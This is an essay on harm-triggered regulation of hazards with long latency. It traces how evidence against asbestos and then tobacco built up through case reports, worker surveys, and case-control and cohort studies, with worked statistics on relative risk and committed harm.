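# Regulating technologies whose harms appear only after long latency

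## How harm-triggered regulation works and what latency does to it

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A hundred years later the British government decided to ban white asbestos, the last type still legal to sell there.

Both dates appear at the start of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of fourteen similar histories. Neglect explains much of the delay in many of them, but some of it comes from the type of rule and would have occurred even under a diligent government. Harm-triggered regulation means rules that apply, or that an authority can adopt, only once someone has observed harm and tied it to its cause. Latency is the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of the harm it causes. Gee and Greenberg put it at 10 to 40 years for asbestos in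 *Asbestos*, their chapter of the same collection. A worker who first breathes the dust at twenty may be sixty when the evidence that would trigger the rule appears.

### Four ways to control a hazard

Harm-triggered regulation begins when people fall ill. A doctor, union or statistician notices more cases than expected, and researchers trace the excess to a cause. An authority then decides whether the evidence meets its trigger (the finding that the law requires before a restriction applies) and, if so, writes the rule. This approach has clear advantages, because the regulator knows that the hazard is real and nobody loses a useful product to a mistaken fear.

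It works well when harm follows exposure quickly. In the late summer of 1854 cholera killed about 500 people in ten days in one parish of central London. The physician John Snow found that nearly all of the 83 people who died in the first days had drunk from the pump in Broad Street. Snow recommended removing its handle, and the authorities did so the next day. The European Environment Agency treats this as an early act of precaution, since most medical opinion rejected Snow's theory and Robert Koch did not announce the discovery of the responsible bacterium until 1884. But people were already dying, so it was a response to harm as well. It could pay off at once because cholera shows itself within hours. (The outbreak was already waning when the handle came off, so the removal prevented further infections rather than ending the epidemic.)

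Approval before sale, by contrast, requires the producer to satisfy an authority before anyone can buy the product. Most countries regulate medicines this way. Trials usually last months or a few years, which is too short to reveal a disease that takes thirty years to develop, so approval has to rely on animal tests and on surrogates, measurable markers that stand in for the outcome that matters.

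A government can also restrict a product already on sale because of an early signal, an observation it takes as evidence of future harm. The United States has done this more often than its reputation suggests. The Delaney Clause, part of American food law from the late 1950s to 1996, banned additives that caused cancer in animals, without requiring evidence of cancer in humans. In 1977 the country banned chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer, from aerosol cans, several years before most of Europe.

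Liability makes producers pay for harm after it occurs, rather than restricting the product, in the hope that the prospect of paying will encourage care. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors that determine whether liability works better than regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the producer could pay in full, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Long latency especially reduces the chances of full payment and of a lawsuit, because companies fold, records disappear, and victims die without learning what made them ill. Even a solvent company has less reason to take care. If it discounts future costs at 5% a year, a payment of £1 million due in thirty years is worth about £231,000 today, or about £116,000 if only half of the victims ever sue.

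Suing before illness appears does not solve the problem. People exposed to toxic substances have brought claims for fear, for increased risk and for the cost of medical monitoring, but *Tortious Toxics* (2001), a law review article, describes plaintiffs facing the same obstacles whichever claim they bring. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right level of risk, because regulators lack knowledge and producers may escape paying. Using both is generally better for society.

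### Delay, diffuseness and attribution

A regulator who waits for harm faces three obstacles that are easily confused. Everyday cases show how they differ.

If a plumber leaves a joint dripping behind a wall, the harm is delayed because the beam below can rot for ten years before the ceiling comes down. The owner can then see all of the damage and the joint that caused it, but in the second year nobody could have seen either without opening the wall.

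Diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people that no single case stands out. If a petrol pump delivers one per cent less than its dial shows, for example, the loss is immediate and has one cause, but no driver notices a few missing pence.

Attribution means showing that a particular cause, product or company produced a given harm. This can be difficult even when the harm is severe and appears quickly. Someone who eats at three stalls at a fair and is violently ill that night cannot tell which stall to blame.

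More data will expose a harmful petrol pump, and a laboratory can test goods still on market stalls, but neither helps much when the harm is delayed. If a disease takes thirty years to appear, a study of a million people five years after their first exposure will find nothing.

Deane saw part of this. In a passage that Gee and Greenberg quote from the 1898 report, Deane said the only convincing proof of injury would be "reliable comparative statistics of mortality", which Deane thought practically impossible to get in the time available. Epidemiologists now make that comparison with the relative risk, the rate of a harm among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, gives an example in which 40 of 100 exposed people fall ill within a year, against 20 of 200 unexposed people.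 That example is in the top row of the table. The other two rows are invented, and in both the exposure makes one extra person in a hundred ill.

| Case | Rate among exposed | Rate among unexposed | Relative risk | Share of exposed cases due to the exposure, if the link is causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example from Green and colleagues | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | 75% |
| One extra case per hundred, rare disease | 1.01% | 0.01% | 101 | 99% |
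| One extra case per hundred, common disease | 21% | 20% | 1.05 | 5% |

The toll is the same in both invented cases. Researchers studying a thousand workers would expect about ten cases of the rare disease instead of the normal 0.1, and a single alert doctor might spot the excess. With the common disease, they would need roughly 25,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 21% rate from a 20% rate. Most studies are smaller than that. The European Environment Agency warns in a later volume that readers then take a statistically non-significant result as evidence of no hazard.

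The last column matters for attribution. Epidemiology can show that a substance causes a disease in a group, which lawyers call general causation. Whether it caused the disease in a particular patient, called specific causation, is a separate question. At a relative risk of exactly 2, half of the exposed patients would have fallen ill anyway, and the statistics don't show which half. Some American courts have based a rule of proof on a relative risk of 2.

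A few diseases seem to avoid the difficulty because only one agent causes them. The 2025 edition of the American judges' manual gives two examples of such "signature diseases": asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and a vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers took the synthetic hormone DES in pregnancy. In Schachtman Law's *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual*, a defence lawyer objects that the cancer also occurs, rarely, in women not exposed to DES, and that doctors often cannot tell asbestosis from lung scarring of unknown origin. The objection about DES is fair, though a very high relative risk identifies the cause nearly as well as a signature disease does.

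### A steady case

Suppose that 100,000 people are first exposed to a hazard each year and that 1% of them die of it exactly thirty years later. No one dies of it for the first thirty years, and then 1,000 people die each year.

Suppose also that within five years of the first deaths the regulator has counted them, found the cause and banned the product outright. By then 5,000 people have died. But the product has been on sale for 35 years and 3.5 million people have been exposed to it, of whom 35,000 in total will die. The remaining 30,000 deaths are committed harm, meaning harm that past exposure will still cause even if all exposure stops today.

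That 30,000 is the yearly toll multiplied by the latency, and once the deaths have started it does not depend on how fast the regulator moves. A ban would leave 30,000 deaths still to come whether it came on the day of the first death or twenty years later. Banning the technology a year earlier saves 1,000 lives, but only a ban before the first death can reduce the backlog. With a latency of one day, the same yearly toll would leave about three deaths to come.

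The ban will also look useless in the mortality figures for thirty years. It ends the risk to new people at once, but deaths from past exposure continue at 1,000 a year.

Real bans have more exceptions than this one. The UK Government's *The Asbestos (Prohibitions) (Amendment) Regulations 1999* (1999) exempted certain aircraft parts until 2004 and some protective clothing until 2005, and set no end date for diaphragms in existing chlorine plants. Kazan-Allen notes in *Asbestos Finally Banned in the United Kingdom* that asbestos products already in place could stay until the end of their service life. Exposure therefore continues after sales end.

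Gee and Greenberg report that the Dutch authorities expected 52,600 asbestos victims between 1969 and 2030. They also cite a 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which estimated that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of these victims. Greenpeace is a campaigning group, so the study may overstate the benefit of the earlier ban, but even by its estimate about 18,600 people would still have become victims.

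### When use grows

Steady exposure is the mild case, since successful products spread. Let the number of people newly exposed each year double every D years, and let latency be L years. The harm that all exposure up to today will eventually cause is then proportional to 2^(t/D), where t is today's date. The harm that has already appeared comes only from people exposed at least L years ago, so it is proportional to 2^((t−L)/D). Divide the second expression by the first and the date drops out:

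share of the eventual harm already visible = 2^(−L/D)

The visible share of the harm halves with each doubling of use during one latency period. If use doubles every ten years and the latency is thirty years, there are three doublings, so one eighth of the harm is visible and seven deaths are still to come for each one so far. A shorter latency can hide even more of the harm if use grows faster. If use doubles every year and the latency is five years, there are five doublings and the visible share is one thirty-second.

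The formula also assumes that growth has been going on for a long time. For a young product, the visible share is smaller. If the number of people in the steady case started at the same 100,000 a year but doubled every ten years, and the regulator still banned the product after 35 years, about 6,000 people would have died by then, compared with 5,000 in the steady case. About 143,000 deaths would be still to come, compared with 30,000. A regulator who knew only the death toll would see two fairly similar problems. Sales records would immediately show the difference, which is a reason to collect exposure data long before anyone falls ill.

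Three assumptions hold this up: exponential growth, fixed latency and constant risk.

Growth in a technology's use eventually slows, and the visible share of its harm then rises. Latency also varies. Gee and Greenberg give an average of about 40 years for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and 20 to 25 years for lung cancer. Variation helps the regulator because some cases appear early. If use doubled every ten years, and half of the cases took twenty years to appear and half took forty, about 16% of the harm would be visible, compared with 12.5% if every case took thirty years.

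The assumption of constant risk is the most open to abuse. Today's deaths reflect the dust of decades ago, and factories do get cleaner, so a company can always reply that present conditions are far better. The company may be right, but nobody can show whether it is for another 20 to 40 years, by which time conditions have changed again and it can give the same reply. Gee and Greenberg call this gap in the evidence about current exposure the "latency lacuna".

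### Precaution and the regulator's two errors

The best-known answer to this problem is the precautionary principle. Its usual wording comes from Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective steps to protect the environment. This rules out only one excuse for inaction. It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to act on, or what to do once there is enough.

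A regulator acting under uncertainty can restrict something that proves harmless (a false alarm) or fail to restrict something that proves harmful (a missed warning). In a 1978 analysis that the National Academies summarise, the economist Talbot Page argued for weighing the losses from both errors instead of trying to eliminate one of them. In its simplest form, the rule is to restrict when the probability of harm multiplied by the loss from a missed warning exceeds the probability of safety multiplied by the loss from a false alarm. If the loss from a missed warning is nine times the loss from a false alarm, a probability of harm above 10% is enough to justify restriction.

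Latency makes a missed warning more harmful, because harm that can no longer be prevented builds up before anyone can discover the mistake. It also makes a false alarm hard to correct, because a ban stops the exposure that might have shown the product to be safe. How often each error has happened is disputed, and a rule that weighs the two errors is only as reliable as the probability of harm it uses.

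That probability has to be estimated from the several kinds of evidence available before most of the harm appears. The history of asbestos shows what case reports and studies of workers can establish, and by what year. Tobacco does the same for comparisons between whole groups of people, leaded fuel for measurements of exposure, and endocrine disruptors (chemicals that interfere with hormones) for experiments on animals. These four cases make it possible to ask how often early signals have been right, how much proof the law has required, and which harms from artificial intelligence arrive in the same way.

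## Asbestos: case reports and studies of workers

The evidence against asbestos began with reports of single patients, followed by surveys of workers and finally by counts of deaths among groups of workers over decades. In Britain this took from 1898 to 1965, and for almost all of that time someone could fairly have called the evidence incomplete.

### Cases without a denominator

For Deane's report of 1898, the Medical Inspector of Factories examined the dust under a microscope and saw jagged, glass-like particles. Doctors had also blamed dusty work for some patients' damaged lungs. This evidence included a plausible mechanism and some cases of illness, but nobody could calculate a rate of disease without knowing how many people worked in the dust or for how long. Asbestos was only one of four dusty trades the inspectors picked out that year. Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, a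 history of the first British rules, found further notes in the reports for 1899, 1901, 1906 and 1911. The note for 1899 took up less than six lines of a 536-page volume.

In 1899 Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years, ten of them in the carding room, where machines comb out the fibre. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people working there when he arrived, and that the others had all died at about thirty. Murray repeated this to a government inquiry on compensation in 1906, adding that he had only the patient's word for it. Nobody checked the story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

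The sick man's account of his nine colleagues' deaths was worth checking. Even on the pessimistic assumption that one in five young mill workers would have died within fourteen years anyway, the chance of all nine dying was about one in two million if their deaths were independent. They may not have been, since tuberculosis can spread between people who share a room, and the man may have misremembered. But a clerk could have traced the nine named people in a few weeks at most.

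Also in 1906, a French factory inspector, Auribault, reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile works and included designs for capturing the dust at its source. Fifty deaths are much stronger evidence than one man's recollection, but a death rate cannot be calculated without the number of women employed and their ages. The British Factory Department experimented on rats in 1911, found reasonable grounds for suspicion and pressed for exhaust fans in the dusty processes. It looked again in 1912 and 1917 and decided it had too little evidence to do more.

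Insurers in the United States and Canada had seen enough by 1918 to refuse cover to asbestos workers. An insurer can act on less evidence than a factory inspector, because a false alarm costs it one premium and a missed warning may cost it years of payments. (The insurers later forgot their own caution, Gee and Greenberg note, and asbestos claims did them great damage in the 1990s.)

Newman Taylor's *The Asbestos Story* recounts the case that changed British opinion. Nellie Kershaw died in 1924 at 33, after seven years of spinning asbestos yarn in Rochdale. Her doctor saw ten to twelve such patients a year. The pathologist William Cooke found mineral particles in her scarred lungs and told the inquest that they were the main cause of her death. An autopsy like this is strong evidence of what killed one patient, because it reveals both the scarring and the fibres, but it can't show how many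 other workers will die the same way.

### The survey of 1930

In February 1928 Glasgow's medical officer of health told the Factory Department about an asbestos worker in hospital with scarred lungs. The department sent Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, to find out whether this was a coincidence. Merewether examined 363 workers, while the engineer Charles Price studied the dust. According to Gee and Greenberg, a quarter of the workers had asbestosis, including 66% of those with twenty years or more in the job and none of those with less than four. Newman Taylor puts the figure for the long-serving group at four-fifths. By either account, asbestosis was much more common among workers who had spent longer in the dust, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

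The survey covered only people still at work, so it probably understated the disease by missing those who had left because of bad lungs. This design also tends to miss diseases that kill quickly. A worker can live with asbestosis for years and still be at work when the doctor visits, but mesothelioma usually kills within a year of diagnosis, so a survey of this kind would rarely find a case.

Merewether expected that less dust would greatly reduce the disease within about a decade, and that better methods would eventually almost abolish it. Britain issued its first asbestos rules on 31 December 1931, less than four years after the Glasgow letter.

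### The cancers

Doctors in several countries reported lung cancer in asbestos workers during the 1930s, and in 1943 Germany made it a compensable disease when it accompanied asbestosis. British files recorded 365 deaths with asbestosis between 1924 and 1955, and 65 of those patients also had cancer of the lung or its lining. Sceptics answered that hospitals are more likely to autopsy unusual patients, and that the share of dead patients who had cancer does not measure the risk to living workers.

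Richard Doll's study avoided both objections. In 1953 Turner Brothers, which owned the Rochdale factory, asked Doll, an outside epidemiologist, to study its workers' deaths. Doll identified 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in the dusty areas and calculated how many would have died at the national rates for men of their ages. The expected number of lung cancer deaths was 0.8, but there were 11, according to the review *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*. If asbestos had made no difference, the chance of 11 or more deaths would have been about one in a billion. Gee and Greenberg give the risk as ten times the expected one, though the ratio of these counts is about fourteen. The directors tried to suppress the study, but Doll published it in 1955.

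In the late 1950s a doctor in Kimberley, South Africa, noticed an unusual number of mesotheliomas, tumours of the lung's lining, among his patients, who included housewives, farmers, an insurance agent and an accountant. None of them was working in the asbestos mines at the time. Researchers found the link to asbestos only when they asked where the patients had lived as children. The accountant had left the mining district at the age of seven, and his only later contact with asbestos was auditing a mine's books.

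Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand (1960), in *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province*, described 33 cases. By the time the paper was printed they had 47, of which 45 involved possible exposure to asbestos. They called the pathological evidence inconclusive because only eight of the first 33 patients had signs of asbestosis in their lung tissue. They also had no comparison group, and many healthy people in the mining district must have played on the same waste dumps as some of the patients. The rarity of the disease made up for much of this. Apart from this series, pathologists at a Johannesburg bureau had not found one such tumour among 10,000 lungs in five years. Moreover, four of the patients had been exposed to asbestos in industry and had apparently never been near the mines.

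In the United States, Irving Selikoff turned to a trade union after a company whose factory workers he wanted to study refused him access to its records. In *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia*, Selikoff, Churg and Hammond (1964) listed all 632 men on the rolls of two insulation workers' branches in the New York area at the end of 1942 and traced them for twenty years. The men worked intermittently with materials that often contained only 2% to 20% asbestos. Forty-five of them died of cancer of the lung or its lining, against 6.6 expected. Even if all the men had smoked heavily, smoking would not have explained the excess.

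| Years | Deaths from all causes | Expected | Deaths from cancer of the lung or its lining | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–1947 | 28 | 39.7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 1948–1952 | 54 | 50.8 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 1953–1957 | 85 | 56.6 | 13 | 2.0 |
| 1958–1962 | 88 | 54.4 | 18 | 2.4 |

Selikoff and colleagues explain that men fit enough to work in 1942 were bound to die at a lower rate for a few years than a population that included the sick. A reader who looked only at total deaths in the first row would therefore have wrongly concluded that insulation work was good for men's health.

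In *Mesothelioma of Pleura and Peritoneum Following Exposure to Asbestos*, Newhouse and Thompson (1965) compared 76 mesothelioma patients at the London Hospital with 76 patients who had other illnesses, asking the patients or their relatives about past jobs and addresses. Forty of the mesothelioma patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, compared with nine of the others. Those exposed at home included several women who had washed or brushed their husbands' work clothes, and two men whose sisters had worked at an asbestos factory when the men were small boys. Among patients with neither kind of exposure, 11 of 36 with mesothelioma had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory, compared with 5 of 67 with other illnesses.

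The main weakness of such a study is that it relies on memory. One patient had worked in a factory for two months in 1941, before marrying, and his widow had never heard of it. But missing an exposure like his would make the real link look weaker. As a partial check, Newhouse and Thompson also looked at 17 patients whose first diagnosis of mesothelioma had turned out to be wrong, and found no exposure in any of them.

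### Why short studies reassure

In the London series, the time from first exposure to death ranged from 16 to 55 years. *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers* (Peto, Seidman and Selikoff, 1982) found that the death rate from mesothelioma rises with roughly the third or fourth power of the time since first exposure. At the third power, a worker's risk 40 years after first exposure is 64 times the risk at 10 years.

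Suppose that a group of people start work together and 100 of them die of mesothelioma within forty years. Leave deaths from other causes aside. If the rate follows the third power of time, the running total follows the fourth:

| Years since first exposure | Deaths so far, third power | Deaths so far, fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 6 | 3 |
| 30 | 32 | 24 |
| 40 | 100 | 100 |

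A careful ten-year study of this group would most likely find no deaths. A study of a group ten times as large would find between one and four of the thousand deaths that would eventually occur. An increase in lung cancer is even harder to detect early, because some cases occur in any group of workers and the first few extra ones look like chance.

### The latency lacuna, step by step

The Rochdale factory introduced new dust controls in the early 1930s, and lung cancer from asbestos takes 20 to 25 years to appear. A study in 1953 of men with twenty years' service therefore covered men who had started by 1933, under the old dust conditions. When Doll's results appeared, the company took some comfort from the fact that these men had started under the old conditions. But men who had started later had been exposed too recently to show much cancer, however dangerous their conditions were.

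Turner Brothers and Doll returned to the question in the mid-1960s. Tweedale (2007), in *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology*, reports that only 198 men had worked in the factory for twenty years or more by 1961. The new study concluded that the hazard had possibly been "completely eliminated", though it was too early to assert this with confidence. The company preferred the conclusion without the caveat. In 1971 Selikoff told a company doctor that the men needed at least thirty years of follow-up. Later in the decade Doll and Julian Peto found excess lung cancer among men who had started after 1933. It had taken some forty years to answer the question about the dust of the 1930s. By then Britain had a new dust limit, introduced in 1969, and nobody could yet show its effect.

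The argument that the dust was now under control was also old. Murray had told the 1906 inquiry that factories were taking considerable trouble to limit dust.

One way to estimate the risk from today's lower dust levels without waiting decades for deaths to appear is to calculate the risk per unit of dust from old exposures. That requires measurements, and Rochdale had no reliable ones from before the 1960s. The company believed that some jobs had averaged as much as 26 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, while Peto argued that averages after 1931 had never exceeded 15. The dispute mattered because, for the same number of deaths, higher past exposures imply a lower risk per fibre. If 10% of workers had died at 26 fibres and risk is proportional to dust, exposure at the limit of 2 fibres set in 1969 would kill 0.8% of workers. The figure would be 1.3% if the same 10% had died at 15 fibres.

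Gee and Greenberg conclude that regulators should assume today's exposure to a carcinogen is unsafe unless there is good evidence that it is safe, and should take measures in proportion to the expected benefit.

### The pensioners' party

When Gee visited British asbestos factories in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers took reassurance from the retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party after twenty or thirty years in the dust. Gee and Greenberg call this the "pensioners' party fallacy", because the people whose illness could have proved the danger were dead or too ill to attend. Turner Brothers' doctor had made the same mistake in 1952, reporting after a visit to the Canadian mines that many workers over 70 were still active and vigorous.

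Of the 632 men on Selikoff's union list, 377 were alive at the end of 1962. Examining only these survivors would not have revealed that the other 255 had died, when national rates predicted about 200 deaths. Deane had warned of this problem in 1898, noting that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it.

The same selection affected Merewether's survey and the first row of the New York table, and it always makes the workplace look safer than it is. Correcting for it requires listing everyone who ever started work there and finding out what became of them, which takes decades unless someone has kept such a list.

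### Why the 1931 rules failed

The British rules were the first in the world to control asbestos dust. They required exhaust ventilation at the dusty machines, or breathing apparatus. Medical surveillance and compensation were introduced alongside them. A committee of inspectors and manufacturers decided which processes needed ventilation. Merewether had found little asbestosis among spinners, so the committee used the dust level of one type of spinning as its threshold and required nothing of cleaner processes.

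Most of the people at risk worked outside the asbestos industry. The 1931 census counted only 4,286 people in the industry, but insulation fitters, dockers, carpenters and plumbers also worked with its products. The rules exempted occasional exposure and work on board ships. The trade unions had asked for compulsory ventilation in ship refitting, but the Deputy Chief Inspector rejected this as impractical. Of the 31 London patients who had been exposed to asbestos at work, only 10 had held jobs that the rules covered. Julian Peto later called cancer researchers' focus on factories a "stupid mistake".

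The rules also addressed only asbestosis, the disease then known, which usually develops after years of breathing heavy dust. Mesothelioma can follow a few months' exposure. One surgeon who died of it at 47 had, as a student and trainee, used a London hospital's tunnels, where the pipe insulation was damaged. Strict control of asbestosis would still have prevented some cancers that nobody had yet discovered. The 1969 limit still took no account of cancer, and Peto told a government inquiry in the 1970s that asbestosis alone would affect one worker in ten at that level.

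The Factory Inspectorate brought two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The number could be low because factories obeyed or because nobody looked. Bartrip favours the first explanation and quotes Merewether's praise for the industry in 1942. But an official investigation in the 1970s severely criticised the inspectors over one Yorkshire plant, and Tweedale, who worked through the archive of Turner Brothers' parent company, argues that most of the supposed clean-up never happened. Both may be right about different factories, since Tweedale's criticism falls most heavily on the group's plants outside Rochdale.

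### The charge of hindsight

Bartrip thinks that historians have been unfair to the people involved, because a modern reader can string together a few lines from 1898, 1906 and 1910 and create an alarm that nobody felt at the time. A standard work on dangerous trades in 1902 mentioned asbestos once in 891 pages, and a chest specialist still called asbestosis a "new" disease in 1929. Once the inspectors had good evidence, they moved quickly, and the unions' own medical adviser, a former chief medical inspector for the government, praised their speed.

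Other figures support him. In *A Further Study of the Incidence of Cancer of the Lung*, Kennaway and Kennaway count 2,699 deaths from silicosis, the disease caused by stone dust, in England and Wales between 1939 and 1944, compared with 75 from asbestosis. An inspector with limited time who set priorities by the number of deaths would have focused on silica.

Bartrip is less convincing on whether the rules worked. He points out that asbestosis deaths in 1957 were double those of 1931, while imports were more than 600% higher, so deaths had fallen relative to the size of the industry. But the men in Selikoff's group who died of asbestosis died, on average, almost 46 years after their first exposure, so too little time had passed for most people handling asbestos in 1957 to have died of it. Doll's finding that disease became rarer as men spent fewer years in the old conditions is better evidence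 that the rules helped, although those men had often started later too. The rules probably reduced the risk at Rochdale without removing it.

Tweedale does not name Bartrip, but his account and that of Gee and Greenberg together offer a reply to the charge of hindsight. In 1906 it would have been enough to follow up Murray's patient and keep a list of workers, without knowing that asbestos was deadly, and Gee and Greenberg maintain that long-term surveys were possible at the time. The charge also becomes weaker with each decade, since British use kept growing after the studies of 1955 to 1965 and builders kept sawing asbestos board. When Tweedale raised this with Doll in 1998, Doll replied that in the 1950s and 1960s no one thought the cancer risk was proportional to dose down to trivial levels.

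Bartrip seems right about blame in the early years. But if honest and competent inspectors could not have recognised the danger before the late 1920s, that counts against harm-triggered regulation, because the rules would have come roughly thirty years after the first warning even with nobody at fault.

### What the delay cost

H. Heerings estimated for Greenpeace that an earlier Dutch ban on asbestos, in 1965, would have spared about 34,000 people. Heerings chose that year because most experts by then accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. The ban would also have saved 41 billion of the 67 billion guilders that the Dutch government expected in building and compensation costs.

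The estimate may be too high, because it comes from a campaigning group and rests on a guess about how completely a country would have obeyed a ban in 1965. However, the count stops at 2030, which lowers the estimate by leaving out many people first exposed around 1990 who will fall ill later.

British forecasts show how little of the toll was visible at any one time. Greenberg and Davies (1974) estimated that Britain had about 120 definite mesotheliomas a year, but thought this might be a considerable undercount. In 1982 the epidemiologist Richard Peto projected 50,000 asbestos deaths over thirty years. Gee, then a union official, expected 70,000, and Nancy Tait, whose husband had died of mesothelioma, expected 75,000. Julian Peto's 1995 projections were at least three or four times Richard Peto's figure, and a quarter of the deaths in the 1995 study were among building and maintenance workers.

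Shortly before 2020, Newman Taylor expected British mesothelioma deaths to peak that year at about 2,500, some twenty times the 1974 count, with a similar number of deaths from asbestos lung cancer. He forecast another 50,000 to 60,000 mesothelioma cases between 2020 and 2050, with about 500 a year still occurring in 2050, half a century after Britain's ban. He adds that outside Europe and the United States, companies still mine asbestos and builders still use it widely as cheap insulation and fireproofing.

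## Tobacco: comparing smokers with non-smokers

A doctor who saw several patients with scarred lungs could notice that they had all worked with asbestos, because most people had not. Smoking was too common to stand out in this way. According to *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005), 80% of British men smoked in 1950, so most men with lung cancer smoked, but so did most men without it. To connect smoking with the disease, researchers had to compare how common it was among people with lung cancer and people without it.

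### A rise with several explanations

Lung cancer killed 612 people in England and Wales in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947, according to the official records that Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill cite in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950). Many doctors attributed the increase to better diagnosis, since X-rays now revealed tumours that might once have been mistaken for bronchitis. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* lists air pollution, poison gas from the First World War, the influenza pandemic of 1918–19 and tobacco among the causes suspected in the 1920s. Doll and Hill, both smokers, expected to find that the cause was tarred roads or car exhaust. Animal tests supported this expectation, because substances from burnt coal caused more cancer on the skin of mice than tobacco tar did.

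Better diagnosis could explain only part of the rise in lung cancer deaths. The statistician Percy Stocks noted that recorded deaths had grown as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best hospitals. Between 1901–20 and 1936–39, the age-adjusted death rate also rose about tenfold among men but less than fourfold among women, although both had the same doctors. In 1947, Ernest Kennaway pointed to cigarettes based on such figures. According to *Medicine and the Public*, his work had little influence because the medical profession did not yet accept statistical correlation as a way to explain a disease.

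Cigarette sales did not obviously match the deaths either. British adults smoked an average of one cigarette a day in 1905, two in 1915, four in 1933 and six in 1941. Doll and Hill plotted tobacco consumption against lung cancer deaths and saw that the deaths had grown much faster over 25 years. They wondered whether farmers had begun spraying tobacco with something harmful, such as arsenic.

Latency explains much of the mismatch between tobacco sales and lung cancer deaths. Many of the men who died of lung cancer in 1947 had been smoking since the 1910s, and figures for total tobacco sales did not show their switch from pipes to cigarettes. The lag is easier to see in the United States, where cigarette consumption per adult peaked in 1963 and the lung cancer death rate among men peaked around 1990. Between those peaks, consumption often fell while the death rate rose.

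### Working back from the patients

In a case-control study, researchers ask people who already have a disease about their past, then ask similar people without the disease the same questions. This method suits slow diseases because the patients' latency period has already passed, so researchers don't have to wait for people to fall ill.

In Germany in 1939, F. H. Müller compared 86 men who had lung cancer with 86 healthy men. Three of the men with cancer were non-smokers, compared with fourteen of the healthy men. English-speaking researchers took little notice. In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a far larger American study. Of 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of male patients with other illnesses.

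Doll and Hill's study appeared a few months later. Between April 1948 and October 1949 their interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and 709 patients without cancer, matched by sex and age group. Doll and Hill defined a smoker as anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year.

| Men in the London study | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| With lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
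| With other diseases | 622 | 27 |

These numbers can give the relative risk of lung cancer for smokers, but not the rate among them, because the researchers chose to interview equal numbers of people with and without the disease. Suppose a city has S smokers, each with a risk r₁ of the disease, and N non-smokers, each with a risk r₀. The ratio of smokers to non-smokers will be S·r₁ to N·r₀ among the patients and S to N among controls who are typical of the city. Dividing the first ratio by the second leaves r₁/r₀, the relative risk. For the London men this is (647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27), or about 14.

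In *When truth is unwelcome*, Thun gives the same figure and adds that the method for calculating it did not yet exist in 1950. Thun puts the American relative risk at nearly 7, although the percentages above give about 13.

The London figure is based on only two non-smokers with cancer, so the uncertainty from chance alone runs from roughly 3 to 59. The comparison by amount smoked is more reliable because it involves hundreds of patients. Among the men who smoked, 26.0% of those with cancer had smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those without.

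The interviewers nearly always knew which patients were thought to have lung cancer, and might have questioned them harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could test this because 209 of the people interviewed as lung cancer patients turned out not to have the disease. Their smoking habits resembled those of the other patients without lung cancer. Using hospital patients as controls probably made the link between smoking and lung cancer look weaker, since later research showed that smoking causes many of the other illnesses that put people in hospital.

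One finding did not fit. Patients with lung cancer were slightly less likely than the others to say that they inhaled.

### Following the doctors

In a cohort study, researchers record people's habits while they are well, then track who dies and of what, so illness cannot bias their answers. *The British Doctors' Study (1951–2001)* describes how Doll and Hill posted a short questionnaire to 59,600 doctors in October 1951. Doctors were easy to trace because they had to stay on the medical register to practise. Usable replies came from 34,439 men.

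Doll and Hill published their first results in 1954, when 36 of the men over 35 had died of lung cancer, none of them a lifelong non-smoker. The study produced results this quickly because the doctors who smoked had been doing so for decades before it began, so much of the latency period had already passed. A study of workers at a new asbestos factory would have found almost nothing in the same time.

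The table's rates cover the full fifty years and come from *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005).

| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelong non-smokers | 16.9 | 1 |
| Former cigarette smokers | 68.8 | 4.1 |
| 1–14 cigarettes a day | 130.6 | 7.7 |
| 15–24 a day | 233.8 | 13.8 |
| 25 or more a day | 415.2 | 24.6 |

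For all current cigarette smokers together the relative risk is 14.7, very close to the result from the London hospitals.

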